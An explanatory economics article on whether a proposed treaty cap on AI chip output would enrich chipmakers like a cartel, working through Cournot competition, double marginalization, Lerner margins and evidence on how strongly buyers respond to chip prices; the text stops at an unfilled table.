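# Would a Binding Cap on AI Chip Output Enrich Chip Producers Like a Government-Backed Cartel?

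## What is an AI chip output cap, and why compare it to a cartel?

An AI chip output cap is a legal limit on how many AI chips the world's producers may make in a given period, usually a year. AI chips, also called AI accelerators, are processors for training or running AI models; the best-known examples are Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Some people who want to slow AI down have proposed limiting the supply of these chips, because developing a leading AI model takes thousands of them and only a few companies can make them.

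When less of a good reaches the market, buyers bid up its price, and sellers can earn more from a smaller quantity. Oil-exporting countries have sometimes cut production for this reason. A cap on AI chip output could similarly enrich the companies under it and the countries that host them.

### From design to server

Different companies handle different steps in producing an AI chip, and most steps have only a handful of suppliers. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). AMD is a smaller rival, and Broadcom helps Google with its TPUs. None of these companies owns a factory that could make its most advanced processors, so they send their designs to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for others. TSMC, a foundry in Taiwan, makes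 roughly 90 percent of the most advanced chips, according to *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington.

The foundry prints circuits onto logic wafers, silicon discs that it cuts into processors. Each processor sits next to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that supply data fast enough to keep the processor busy. Samsung, SK hynix and Micron make HBM. The memory industry had more than 20 significant producers in the 1990s, but repeated gluts bankrupted many of them until these three dominated. HBM takes three to four times as many wafers per gigabyte as ordinary memory, so when the three companies make more of it, they have less capacity left to make memory for phones and laptops.

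Advanced packaging joins processor and memory into one accelerator. TSMC leads here too, with a technique called CoWoS that nearly every major AI chip relies on. Packaging was the main bottleneck in 2023, and it can still hold up production. CNAS cites reports that analysts cut their forecast of Google's 2026 output from four million chips to three million because of a lack of CoWoS capacity. Taiwanese contract manufacturers such as Foxconn and Quanta then build the accelerators into servers.

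ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that chip factories use to print the finest circuit patterns. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) also names the lens maker Zeiss and two suppliers of measuring and inspection tools, KLA and Applied Materials. The main exception to this concentration is China, which has a young supply chain of its own and already produces some notable AI chips.

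AI chip output is limited today even without a cap. Memory makers and TSMC invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, partly because they feared another glut, and a new factory takes two to four years to build, sometimes longer. CNAS concludes that these past decisions now determine how many AI chips can be made. That limit will rise as new factories open, but a legal cap would still hold. TSMC's chief executive said in April 2026 that supply would not meet demand until 2027, and SK hynix's chief executive has said that the memory shortage could last until 2030.

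### Monitoring chips and limiting them

Proposals for governing chip production include both monitoring and output limits. Inspectors who monitor production count the chips and track where they go, but producers may make as many as they can sell. An output limit caps the number they may make. Monitoring adds some cost and delay, but only a limit can create lasting scarcity, so the comparison with a cartel applies only to limits.

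Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival. Under their November 2025 draft agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans the largest training runs and puts nearly all AI chips under inspection. Article VI, which covers chip production, is mostly about monitoring. Inspectors would follow each chip from the making of its memory and logic through packaging and assembly to a declared data center. If they could not monitor a factory, it would have to stop making AI chips until they could.

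Only the seventh paragraph of that article addresses quantity. The MIRI draft requires monitoring but leaves a cap optional: the Executive Council, with the United States and China as its first members, "may impose limits on total annual production of AI chips." The limits are meant to prevent what arms-control specialists call breakout, in which a country that has stockpiled chips leaves the agreement and builds a superintelligence before anyone can stop it. They should leave room to replace aging chips and for modest growth in approved uses. The paragraph gives no number and no rule for dividing the total among companies. In their commentary on the article, also on the website If Anyone Builds It, the drafters say that they want production to continue because the chips are useful, and they mention a complete ban on new AI chips only as an alternative if monitoring proves infeasible.

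In a paper that first appeared in June 2025, Al Ramiah and colleagues explicitly call for a cap on chip output. It is part of their "Compute Pause Button," a set of controls that would let governments halt dangerous training runs by restricting computing power. The controls also include a global registry of chipmakers' reported volumes, used only for monitoring. Under the cap, the United States, the European Union, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan would each give their manufacturers quotas, or permitted shares of the total, and coordinate them through an international agreement or a "Chip Producers Alliance." A company that exceeded its quota could face fines, lose its license to produce, or lose access to lithography tools and design software.

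The proposal's models include the annual quota that the US Drug Enforcement Administration sets for controlled drugs and the Agricultural Adjustment Act of 1933, under which the US government paid farmers to grow less. The proposal also cites OPEC, the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries, so the comparison with oil producers comes from an advocate of the cap. However, it presents OPEC as an example of coordination and does not discuss what the cap would do to chip profits.

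Most other plans for slowing AI do not cap chip output. *The Closing Window* (2026), which builds on the MIRI draft, outlines a regime with close tracking of production but no ceiling. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) offers the US government four options, from a temporary pause to a maximum level of risk, all of which govern what AI companies do with the chips they have. *AI 2040*, a scenario from the same group, the AI Futures Project, recommends an international slowdown. One online commenter preferred a variant with "heavy restrictions on compute supply" and guessed that this alone might gain 15 to 30 years. The scenario does include a conditional cap on consumer chips. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, if production of consumer hardware were heading for about twice its current level, governments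 might need a cap-and-trade system, which fixes total output and issues permits that companies can buy and sell.

No government appears to have adopted a cap on AI chip output. US rules control where chips go. The nearest precedent was the Biden administration's AI Diffusion framework of January 2025, which capped the computing power that most countries could import. The Trump administration rescinded it. Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026) reported that by March 2026 officials had drafted a rule that would require permission for virtually all exports of accelerators. *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole Ahead Of Trump Meeting* (Wang, 2026) describes a November 2026 rule that gives the commerce secretary discretion over which buyers need extra safeguards.

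Controls of this sort can redirect chips without reducing their number. When uncertainty over the rules stalled sales of Nvidia's H200 to China in March 2026, the company moved the factory capacity to newer chips for American customers. There is also little political support for a limit at present. In September 2026, President Trump rejected an industry proposal to slow the development of the most advanced models, saying that America must stay ahead of China, and the executive behind the proposal conceded that a verifiable limit between the two countries might be unachievable (Hsiao, 2026, *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend*).

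### The cartel argument

A cartel is a group of rival producers who agree to limit output or fix prices so that all of them earn more. For example, three quarries that supply the same town form a cartel if they agree to each cut production by a fifth.

As an invented example, suppose that producers would make 10 million accelerators next year without a cap. A cap of 12 million would change nothing, but a cap of 8 million would be binding because it is below what they would otherwise make. Suppose also that each accelerator costs $10,000 to make and sells for $30,000 without the cap and $40,000 with it. The extra $10,000 is a scarcity rent, the part of a price above cost that exists only because supply is limited. The seller already earned the other $20,000 of profit before the cap, and it may come from other sources, such as a design or software that competitors cannot match.

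How much a cap raises the price depends on the price elasticity of demand, which is the percentage fall in the quantity bought when the price rises by one percent. If a 10 percent price rise makes buyers purchase 5 percent fewer chips, the elasticity is 0.5. Economists call demand inelastic when the elasticity is below one, as in this example. When the price rises, buyers then spend more in total on fewer chips.

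Rivals who want to exploit this ordinarily face several obstacles. Competition law in the United States and most other large economies forbids them to agree on output. If they agree anyway, each member gains by secretly selling more than its share while the others hold back. High prices also attract new producers that aren't part of the agreement. And a member that keeps to its quota can still take customers from the others by releasing a better product.

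A treaty could remove all of these obstacles at once. Governments would order the restriction, so the companies would not have to conspire. Publicly funded inspectors would catch cheats. Newcomers would struggle to get equipment, since the MIRI draft requires the Executive Council to agree unanimously before anyone transfers chipmaking machinery, even between member countries, and sets a presumption of refusal for countries outside the treaty. The draft would also weaken competition on quality, because it restricts research into faster or more efficient AI chips. Memory makers would benefit further because a cap would stop their competitors from overbuilding. Companies in their industry have historically built too many factories in good years and gone bankrupt in bad ones. On this view, a treaty would give chip producers limits on competition that they may not lawfully arrange themselves.

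That argument is serious, and the details of the drafts support it surprisingly well. It shows that a cap could hold output down, but not whether this would make producers richer. That depends on the answers to two questions.

One question is whether the producers' total profit would rise, since a cap raises the profit on each chip but reduces the number sold. In the invented example, their profit rises from $200 billion to $240 billion, but with a cap of 4 million chips, the price would have to reach $60,000 just to keep profit at $200 billion. Profit under the cap should also be compared with what producers would have earned over the same years without one. CNAS estimates that AI computing production grows more than threefold a year, so a cap that seemed generous when signed could later prevent many sales. The MIRI draft also creates a problem that ordinary cartels do not face. The same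 agreement that allows the cap would ban the largest training runs, and customers who can no longer train such models have less reason to pay high prices for chips.

The other question is who would get the money. "Chip producers" covers Nvidia, TSMC, three memory makers and many smaller suppliers, all competing for the same scarcity rent. How they would split it depends largely on who holds the quotas. Al Ramiah and colleagues would give quotas to "domestic manufacturers," which, read literally, favors TSMC over Nvidia, since Nvidia owns no chip factories. They put no price on the quotas. If governments auctioned them instead, much of the rent could go to taxpayers.

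A chip cap would also differ from OPEC's quotas in how it is set. OPEC's members set their production with oil revenue in mind. The Executive Council in the MIRI draft would base its cap on how many chips a country could accumulate before it became able to break out. Al Ramiah and colleagues would let governments weigh demand as well as risk, which might give producers an opening to lobby, but they too tie the ceiling to safety and strategic aims. Economists call the quantity that would maximize producers' combined profit the joint monopoly output, and a safety regulator would choose it only by luck. If the regulator decided that the world could safely replace its worn-out chips and add very few, it would set the cap at that level regardless of the effect on Nvidia's earnings.

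## When does a limit on output raise profits, and when does it cut them?

A cap raises producers' combined profits if the gain from higher prices and lower production costs exceeds the revenue lost by selling fewer chips. We can see when this happens in a hypothetical market where the price of a chip equals 100 minus the number sold and each chip costs 20 to make.

### The best output for all producers together

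If producers sell 60 chips, the price is 40 and revenue is 2,400. If they sell 50, the price is 50 and revenue rises to 2,500. If they sell 40, the price is 60 and revenue falls back to 2,400. The elasticity of demand in this market is the price divided by the quantity, so it is 0.67 at 60 chips, 1 at 50 and 1.5 at 40. Revenue peaks where elasticity equals one. In any market, a cut in output raises revenue only where demand is inelastic.

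Profit peaks at a lower output than revenue because making fewer chips also costs less. Cutting output from 50 chips to 40 reduces revenue by 100 but production costs by 200, so profit rises from 1,500 to 1,600. A further cut to 30 chips returns profit to 1,500. The joint monopoly output is therefore 40 chips, and a cap can raise combined profit only if producers would otherwise sell more than that.

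### A single seller

A monopolist needs no cap to arrive at 40 chips. It keeps adding output as long as one more chip brings in more than its marginal cost, the cost of making that one chip. The extra revenue from one more chip equals the price × (1 − 1/elasticity). Setting this equal to marginal cost and rearranging gives the condition for maximum profit:

(price − marginal cost) / price = 1 / elasticity

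The left side is the Lerner index, which Abba Lerner proposed in 1934 as a measure of monopoly power (Elzinga and Mills, *The Lerner Index of Monopoly Power*). At 40 chips the index is (60 − 20) / 60, or two thirds, and the elasticity is 1.5, so the condition holds.

Marginal cost cannot be negative, so the index cannot exceed one and the elasticity at the monopolist's chosen output cannot be below one. A monopolist facing inelastic demand could increase its revenue and reduce its production costs by selling less, so it would already have done so. The cartel argument usually starts from the claim that demand is inelastic because buyers need chips and will pay almost anything for them. But if one seller controlled the whole supply and charged what the market would bear, it would already have raised its price until demand was no longer inelastic. A binding cap could then only lower its profit.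 In the example, a cap of 30 chips would reduce the monopolist's profit by 100, and a cap of 20 would reduce it by 400.

### Rival sellers

Competitors together sell more than a monopolist would, so a cap can raise their combined profits by bringing output closer to the monopoly level. Augustin Cournot, in *Researches into the Mathematical Principles of the Theory of Wealth* (1838), imagined two owners of identical springs who supply the same market. Each owner chooses how much to sell, taking the other's quantity as given.

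Suppose two rival chip producers start at the joint monopoly output, each selling 20 chips and earning a profit of 800. If one raises its output to 30, the price falls from 60 to 50, but its profit rises to 900 while its rival's drops to 600. The rival then raises its output to 25, the first cuts back to 27.5, and the adjustments shrink until each sells about 26.7. Together they now sell 53.3 chips at a price of 46.7 for a combined profit of 1,422, which leaves both worse off than when they started. This happens because each producer, when it expands, considers the lower price on its own chips but not the loss to its rival.

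Demand at this point is inelastic, with an elasticity of 0.88, but neither rival can raise its profit by cutting output alone. Cournot concluded that the more profitable arrangement could last only through "a formal engagement" between the producers. A legal cap would have the same effect. If the government limits the total to 40 chips and gives each rival a quota of 20, their combined profit returns to 1,600. A tighter cap still leaves them better off than no cap until it reaches 26.7 chips, where the price is 73.3 and combined profit is back to 1,422. Below that, they earn less than they would without a cap.

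The same pattern holds for any number n of equal rivals, whose uncapped output is 80 × n/(n + 1). Combined profit is Q × (80 − Q), where Q is total output, so it is the same at 53.3 chips as at 26.7 (two rivals), and the same at 60 as at 20 (three rivals). A cap raises combined profit if it is below uncapped output but above 1/n of it.

| Equal rivals | Chips sold without a cap | Combined profit without a cap | Cap below which combined profit falls short of that |
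|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 1,600 | 40 |
| 2 | 53.3 | 1,422 | 26.7 |
| 3 | 60 | 1,200 | 20 |
| 4 | 64 | 1,024 | 16 |
| 10 | 72.7 | 529 | 7.3 |

The more competition producers face, therefore, the more they can gain from a cap, and the further a regulator can set it from the most profitable level and still raise their profits. Three equal rivals, for example, would profit from a rule that cut their output by almost two thirds.

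The 1/n rule depends on demand being a straight line. If the elasticity were instead 1.5 at every price, a cap could eliminate about 95 percent of two rivals' output before their combined profit fell below its uncapped level, because a few buyers would still pay more than seven times the original price. Nobody knows what AI companies would pay if chips were that scarce, so the rule is a poor guide to how much output a real cap could eliminate before it left producers worse off.

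It also assumes that all producers have the same costs. Cournot pointed out that a monopolist would run its cheapest plants and leave the others idle, while a competitor keeps even a high-cost plant open as long as it earns something. If governments gave out quotas in proportion to past sales, the high-cost plants would stay open, and producers together would earn somewhat less than a monopolist, even if the cap set total output at the level a monopolist would choose.

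### A supplier and its customer

TSMC makes a part of what Nvidia sells, so each depends on the other's sales. A cap that would raise profits for rivals therefore cuts profits for these two companies.

Suppose one supplier makes the chips for 20 each and sells them to one designer, which resells them to the public and has no other costs. The supplier sets its price first. Whatever that price is, the designer adds a markup and buys half as many chips as it could sell without one. The supplier earns the most by charging 60. The designer then charges 80 and sells 20 chips. The supplier earns 800 and the designer 400, for a total of 1,200.

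A single company that owned both businesses would sell 40 chips and earn 1,600. The separate companies sell half as many because each adds a markup without counting the sales that the other loses. Any binding cap moves them further below the 40 chips that would maximize their combined profit. At 15 chips, for example, their combined profit would be 975.

Economists call this double marginalization and usually trace it to *Vertical Integration and Antitrust Policy* (Spengler, 1950). That paper argued that American courts should not treat a merger between a supplier and its customer as illegal in itself, since it can remove one of the markups. *Doubling Back on Double Marginalization* (Linnemer, 2022) credits Cournot with the result first. Cournot had already proved it for copper and zinc, assuming that both metals were used only to make brass, while Spengler's later article gives a numerical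 example but no formal proof.

In Cournot's version, the two monopolists set their prices at the same time. With these numbers, they would sell 26.7 chips and earn 1,422 between them, so the loss is smaller, but a binding cap would still cut their combined profit. The loss grows as more monopolists join the chain. Three in a row, each adding a markup to the price set by the one before, would sell only 10 chips and earn 700 between them.

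Companies can avoid the double markup without merging. Linnemer mentions two-part tariffs, in which the buyer pays a fixed fee plus a price for each unit. If the supplier charged 20 per chip and took the rest of its profit as a fee, the designer would choose to sell 40 chips, and the two could divide a profit of 1,600. They would then behave like a single monopolist and have no reason to want a cap, since any limit below 40 chips would reduce their combined profit.

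High profit margins are therefore a poor sign that a cap would raise profits. In the example, the supplier and designer together keep 75 percent of the final price above cost, while the two rivals keep 57 percent, yet only the rivals would gain from a cap.

A more reliable test compares the elasticity of demand for the finished chip with a threshold, which is 1 divided by the margin of the whole supply chain. A small cut in output raises combined profit if the elasticity is below the threshold. For the two rivals, the elasticity is 0.88 and the threshold is 1.75, so a small cut raises their combined profit. For the supplier and designer, the elasticity is 4 and the threshold is 1.33, so a small cut lowers it. The test works for any mixture of rivals and monopolists.

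### Where AI chips fit

The AI chip industry has features of both cases. The three memory makers, which have a history of gluts, are the closest match to Cournot's springs, while TSMC and Nvidia each dominate their own stage of the supply chain.

Competition at one stage does not guarantee that the whole chain sells too much to maximize its combined profit. If three equal memory makers supplied a single designer in the invented market, and memory were the only cost, the designer would sell 30 chips and the four companies would earn a combined 1,500. A cap would lower that total, although the memory makers could gain from a moderate one if they held the quotas. With two equal designers, the chain would sell exactly the 40 chips that maximize combined profit, so a cap still could not raise it. With three, the chain would sell too much, but even a perfectly chosen cap would raise combined profit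 only from 1,575 to 1,600.

A cap can also add only a little to profits when a dominant designer has a few small competitors. Cournot also considered producers who share a market with others already at full capacity. Suppose that small rivals can make at most 10 chips in total, and that a large designer chooses its own output freely. The large designer would make 35, for a total of 45. A cap on total output could again raise combined profit from 1,575 to at most 1,600, and any cap below 35 would reduce it.

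Actual margins suggest that the industry may be close to the point where a cap would neither raise nor cut profits. Nvidia reported a gross margin of 74.8 percent for the quarter that ended in October 2026. If that margin approximates the Lerner index, the threshold elasticity for Nvidia alone is 1.34. The threshold for the whole chain must be lower, because part of what Nvidia counts as cost is profit for TSMC, the memory makers and others, but it cannot be below 1, because a margin cannot exceed 100 percent. A cap slightly below current output would therefore raise the chain's combined profit if the elasticity of demand for AI chips were below 1, and reduce it if the elasticity were above 1.34. In between, the result depends on the suppliers' margins.

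The same figures show that double markups can do only limited damage. Nvidia's production costs are about a quarter of its revenue, so its suppliers' markups can be at most about a quarter of what buyers pay. By contrast, the supplier's markup was half of the final price in the example of one supplier and one designer.

Demand for AI chips in general must be less elastic than demand for Nvidia's, because some customers move to a rival when Nvidia raises its price, and a cap on the whole industry would close off that option. By Lerner's condition, Nvidia's margin of 74.8 percent implies that it faces an elasticity of 1.34, so the elasticity for the whole industry must be lower than that.

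Elzinga and Mills give a formula for this adjustment, which William Landes and Richard Posner brought into antitrust scholarship in 1981. If rivals cannot expand, the elasticity of the whole market is the dominant firm's share divided by its margin. An illustrative share of 80 percent gives Nvidia's market an elasticity of 1.07. If half of what Nvidia pays its suppliers is above their marginal cost, a cap that cut output slightly would raise the chain's profits as long as the elasticity is below 1.14, as it is here. An assumed share of 90 percent would reverse that result, because the elasticity would be 1.20.

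Gross margin is also an imperfect stand-in for the Lerner index. In a 1995 case against Eastman Kodak, a US Justice Department economist estimated that demand for Kodak's film had an elasticity of 2, and inferred that the company charged twice its marginal cost. The court did not accept this as proof of market power, because Kodak had enormous expenses that short-run marginal cost leaves out. Elzinga and Mills make the same point about technology companies, which often spend heavily before they sell anything. Nvidia's margin after all operating expenses was still 67 percent, so such spending explains only a small part of the gap between its prices and its production costs. It is better to measure how buyers respond to price than to infer it from margins.

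### Producers that charge less than they could

All of these results assume that producers charge whatever the market will bear, and TSMC apparently does not. In June 2026 its chief executive, C.C. Wei, told shareholders that the company would not be able to meet demand for a long time, but that he would keep prices stable (Morales, 2026, *It will be a long time before we can meet customer demand*). The chief financial officer was less firm in an interview, leaving room for price increases but ruling out sudden "fourfold, fivefold" ones (Constantin, 2026, *TSMC does not rule out price rises*).

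A company that sells out at a stable price has to ration its customers. Suppose producers in the invented market can make only 30 chips and charge 50 for each. Buyers want 50 chips at that price, so they go without 20, and the producers make a profit of 900. If a cap lowers output to 25 and the price stays at 50, profit falls to 750. The added scarcity benefits whoever gets chips at the old price and can resell them for more or use them in ways worth more than that price.

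If the producers instead raise the price to 75, the highest at which they can sell all 25 chips, their profit rises to 1,375. The gain comes from the price increase, not the cap. Without the cap, they could have earned 1,500 by charging 70 for the original 30 chips, so the cap reduces the gain by 125.

The two may be hard to separate in practice. A company might keep prices down to protect its relationship with large customers, or to avoid giving them a reason to finance a competitor. A legal limit could partly ease that concern, because customers could blame the law for the shortage and no rival would be free to expand. If a cap led TSMC to charge much more, its shareholders could gain even though the cap reduced the highest profit available to them. Prices may rise somewhat even without a cap. *AI hands foundries pricing power* (Chen, 2026) reported that AI demand was tightening capacity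 at older factories as well as advanced ones, which strengthens foundries in price negotiations.

Rationing also makes a company's profit margin weak evidence about the elasticity of demand. The Lerner condition, which links the two, holds only if the company has set its price to maximize profit, and a company that turns away buyers at its current price has not done so.

### Producers that cannot make more

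Physical limits already hold down AI chip output, and they extend beyond TSMC. In June 2026, Wei described shortages of electricity and equipment as well as chip capacity (Chen, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand is straining entire supply chain, not just chipmakers*).

Full factories can limit output just as a cap does. The two rivals in the earlier example would like to sell 53.3 chips in total. If their factories can make only 40, they already earn 1,600 and have nothing to gain from a cap. If they can make only 30, they earn 1,500 at full prices, and a cap of 25 would reduce that to 1,375. A cap that cuts current production helps them only if their capacity exceeds the joint monopoly output, which is 40 here.

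The cap would benefit producers later, when new factories open. Without a cap, the rivals expand output to 53.3 chips and their combined profit falls to 1,422. With a cap of 40, they keep the 1,600 they earned during the shortage, so the cap raises their combined profit by 178 a year as long as demand stays the same.

The gain also depends heavily on whether the cap is announced before the factories are built. Suppose each chip costs 20, of which 12 goes toward building the factory and 8 toward running it. If the cap is announced before construction, producers save the full 20 on each chip they don't make. If they have already built capacity for 53.3 chips, a cap of 40 saves them only 8 per chip, and their gain shrinks from 178 to 18 because they still have to pay for 13.3 units of idle capacity.

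AI chip companies are making such commitments quickly. TSMC said in June 2026 that it was speeding up its expansion (Wang, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*). Nvidia's commitments to buy supplies rose from $279 billion to $390 billion, according to *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (secwatch.observer, 2026), a summary of the company's November filing. If a cap prevented Nvidia from using those supplies, the contracts would determine how Nvidia and its suppliers split the cost. Either way, that cost would reduce whatever the industry gained from higher prices.

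## How strongly do buyers of AI chips respond to price?

Buyers of AI chips probably respond weakly to price over a few months and more strongly over several years. Economists do not appear to have published an elasticity estimate for accelerators or cloud computing. The evidence therefore comes from demand theory, Nvidia's margins, a recent surge in memory prices and studies of the market for AI services.

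### What demand for chips depends on

Companies buy accelerators to provide AI services, so their demand for chips derives from their customers' demand for those services. The Marshall–Hicks rules, which take their name from the economists Alfred Marshall and John Hicks, link the two. If AI companies compete closely and can buy electricity, buildings and other inputs at fixed prices, then:

elasticity for chips = s × (elasticity for AI services) + (1 − s) × (elasticity of substitution)

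Here s is chips' share of the cost of AI services, and the elasticity of substitution measures how readily companies switch to other inputs when chips become more expensive. If chips are half the cost, the elasticity of demand for chips is the average of the elasticity of substitution and the elasticity of demand for AI services. In that case, if the elasticity of substitution were 0.3, demand for chips would be inelastic unless the elasticity of demand for AI services exceeded 1.7.

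Few inputs can replace chips quickly. More electricity or a larger building cannot make up for a shortage of chips, though a company can run older chips for longer or improve its software. OpenMined's *GPU demand is (~1Mx) distorted by efficiency problems which are being solved* argues that current AI software wastes most of the computing power it uses, and that a company can install a fix the day after someone invents it. AI companies already benefit from such fixes at current prices, so only the extra savings that a higher chip price would prompt count as substitution.

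Chips make up a large part of the cost of at least simple AI services. According to *Inference economics of language models* (2025), GPU rent, which also covers electricity and buildings, appeared to make up more than half of what companies charged for the Meta Llama 3 models they hosted. A larger share makes demand for chips more elastic, provided that customers can give up AI services more easily than AI companies can do without chips. The share is probably smaller for the leading closed models. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) found in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* that open models cost about 90 percent less than closed ones of similar measured intelligence, so developers of closed models may have more room to absorb a rise in chip prices.

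How strongly AI customers respond to price depends on how much of their budget goes to AI. *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity* (2026), a modeling study, assumes a price elasticity of only 0.2 to 0.7 for AI computing, partly because computing and electricity account for little of the value of AI services. AI is a larger expense for heavy users. The research firm SemiAnalysis, for example, spends about 30 percent as much on tokens, the units of text by which AI companies bill, as on employee compensation.

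Under the Marshall–Hicks rules, the elasticity of demand for chips also depends on the supply of other inputs. Electricity and data center sites are scarce, and if a cap left some of them without chips, their suppliers would have to charge less. Buyers could then afford to pay more for each chip, which makes demand for chips less elastic than the formula implies.

### What Nvidia's margin implies

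Nvidia's latest gross margin implies an elasticity of 1.34. Its margins of 75.0 percent one quarter earlier and 73.4 percent a year earlier imply 1.33 and 1.36. The estimate hardly changed while revenue doubled, but that doesn't confirm it, because a company that simply added a customary markup to its costs would also have a steady margin.

The estimate is rough. Gross margin reflects the average cost of production, while Lerner's condition uses the cost of making one more chip. If that cost is below the average, the true elasticity is lower than 1.34. It is also lower if Nvidia holds prices down now to discourage customers from designing their own chips.

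A shortage can make the estimate too low or too high. In the invented market, the price is 100 minus the number sold, and each chip costs 20 to make. If the monopolist has capacity for only 30 chips and charges 70, its margin implies an elasticity of 1.4, while the true figure is 2.3. If it charges only 50 and turns buyers away, its margin implies 1.67, while the true figure is 1. Chips have been scarce. The investor Tomasz Tunguz quotes Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, as saying in 2026 that the company would not have enough capacity to meet demand that year and probably not in 2027 either.

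### The memory shortage as a test

The sharp rise in memory prices in 2025 and 2026 is a partial test of how buyers respond to price. The table shows Micron's quarter-to-quarter changes for DRAM, the type of memory that includes HBM.

| Quarter | Average price | Amount shipped |
|---|---|---|
| September–November 2025 | up about 20% | up slightly |
| December 2025–February 2026 | up about 65% | up about 5% |
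| March–May 2026 | up about 60% | up about 4% |

The first two rows come from Micron's *Fiscal Q1 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025) and *Fiscal Q2 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2026). For the third, Fortune (2026) reported that DRAM revenue rose 67 percent and prices about 60 percent, which implies that volume rose about 4 percent. The pattern continued at SK hynix, though less steeply. The company expected to ship about 10 percent more DRAM in July–September 2026 (S&P Global, 2026), and its total revenue rose 32 percent that quarter (Hsiao, *SK Hynix's record quarter...*, 2026).

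Micron's customers bought more even as its prices more than tripled in nine months, because demand had outgrown supply. Supply was "substantially short of the demand," as Micron put it in December 2025, so prices rose until some buyers gave up.

The size of the price increase still gives a clue about elasticity. If the elasticity of demand for memory were 1, a tripling of the price at constant supply would mean buyers wanted three times as much memory as before at the old price. If it were 0.3, they would have wanted only about 40 percent more. Demand is unlikely to have tripled in nine months, so the elasticity was probably well below 1. But part of the price increase came from a shift toward more expensive products.

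Makers of phones and computers gave up the most memory. Between December and February, Micron shipped less memory to them and more to data centers. *Demand Destruction*, a blog post, reports that forecasters who had expected smartphone sales to grow by 2 percent in 2026 later predicted a 13 percent fall. It also reports that memory rose from about 15 percent of a phone's component cost to about 35 percent. If the other components cost the same as before, memory costs per phone tripled and total component costs rose by about 31 percent. That implies, very roughly, that the elasticity of phone sales was 0.6 with respect to component costs but only 0.14 with respect to the cost of memory. Phone makers also put less memory in each phone.

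Demand for memory can be inelastic even if demand for accelerators is not, because memory is only one part of an accelerator. Suppose memory accounts for a fifth of an accelerator's price and Nvidia passes on any increase dollar for dollar. A 10 percent rise in memory prices then makes accelerators only 2 percent more expensive. If the elasticity for accelerators were 1.5, the elasticity for the memory inside them would be 0.3. The shortage is therefore evidence that memory makers can raise prices a long way, but only weak evidence that the whole supply chain could.

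### Statistical estimates

Older research on memory chips found a far stronger response to price. Siebert and Zulehner (2008), in *The Impact of Innovation and Market Demand on Market Structure*, used quarterly data from 1974 to 2004 and estimated an elasticity of 3.03. To separate the effect of price on demand from the effect of demand on price, they used price changes linked to supply factors, such as the cost of silicon and the number of producers. But their estimate is for a single generation of DRAM, and buyers could switch to the next generation if one was too expensive. Buyers would have fewer substitutes under a cap on all AI chips.

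Recent studies estimate demand for tokens, mostly with data from OpenRouter, a marketplace that resells access to AI models. Demirer and colleagues examined 32,539 daily observations of companies that host open models there. A simple comparison gave an elasticity of 0.55, which is misleading because better models cost more and attract more users. When they compared hosts of the same model, the elasticity rose to 1.08. It was 1.11 after they also adjusted for lasting differences between hosts and daily changes in each model's popularity. *Tokens Aren't Fungible*, a blog post that analyzes OpenRouter data independently, estimates an elasticity of almost exactly 1.

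These figures overstate how much buyers as a whole would cut back if every host raised its price. A buyer who switches hosts is not using fewer tokens, and OpenRouter's software automatically sends some requests to cheaper hosts. Demirer and colleagues conclude that the elasticity for the whole market is substantially smaller.

Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, compared 261 versions of open and closed AI models over more than two years and estimated an elasticity of about 0.7 for a typical version. They found no usable price changes unrelated to quality, and warn that the estimate may be too low if expensive models have advantages not recorded in their data. A seller who really faced an elasticity of 0.7 could increase its profit by raising its price. But the estimate also counts switching to rivals, so the elasticity for the whole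 market is lower than the true figure for one version.

*State of AI* (2026), another study of OpenRouter data, describes demand as inelastic overall, although hobbyists readily switch to cheaper models. OpenRouter's customers are probably more sensitive to price than most, since large companies with negotiated contracts do not buy there. If the price elasticity of demand for all tokens is 0.8, chips make up half the cost of producing tokens, and the elasticity of substitution between chips and other inputs is 0.3, then the price elasticity of demand for chips is 0.55.

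None of these estimates covers chips for training new models. Developers buy those partly to overtake their rivals, and current token sales are a poor guide to how much they would pay.

### Months and years

Over a longer period, customers can build products around cheap AI or give up on expensive AI. *The Economics of Proof-of-Useful-Work* (2026) assumes that the elasticity of demand for AI services is above 1. It cites the Jevons effect, in which using a resource more efficiently increases total use because the lower cost makes new uses worthwhile. Demirer and colleagues doubt this happens in the short run but think it could over several years.

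Zhang and colleagues calculate that the price of AI services of a given quality fell by about 71 percent a year between February 2024 and October 2026. Over the same period, OpenRouter's weekly volume rose from 12 billion tokens to 164 trillion. If the fall in price had caused all of that growth, the long-run elasticity would be almost 3. Much of the growth surely had other causes, including more capable models and OpenRouter's growing popularity, so the true figure is probably much lower.

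GPU rental prices give another hint about elasticity. Suppose better software doubles the work each chip can do while companies keep the same number of chips running. If the elasticity of demand for AI services is 0.7, the price of services falls so far that each chip earns about 26 percent less. If the elasticity is 1.5, each chip earns about 26 percent more. In August 2026, Citadel Securities' *Global Macro Strategy Elastic Expectations* noted that the rental price of Nvidia's newer B200 chips had risen above its May peak, to about $6.17 an hour, even as token prices fell and software improved. The trading firm took this as a tentative sign of elastic demand. But the rental price of the older H100 had fallen 41 percent from its May peak before partly recovering, and demand may have grown for reasons unrelated to price.

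### When a cap would pay

A small cut in output would raise the chain's combined profit if the elasticity is below a threshold somewhere between 1 and 1.34, and reduce it if the elasticity is above that threshold. The threshold is 1.14 if half of what Nvidia pays its suppliers is above their marginal cost. The table uses that assumption to show how larger cuts would change the combined profit. It also assumes that the elasticity is the same at every price and that producers charge as much as buyers will pay.

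| Elasticity for AI chips | Profit if output is 20% lower | Profit if output is 50% lower |
|---|---|---|
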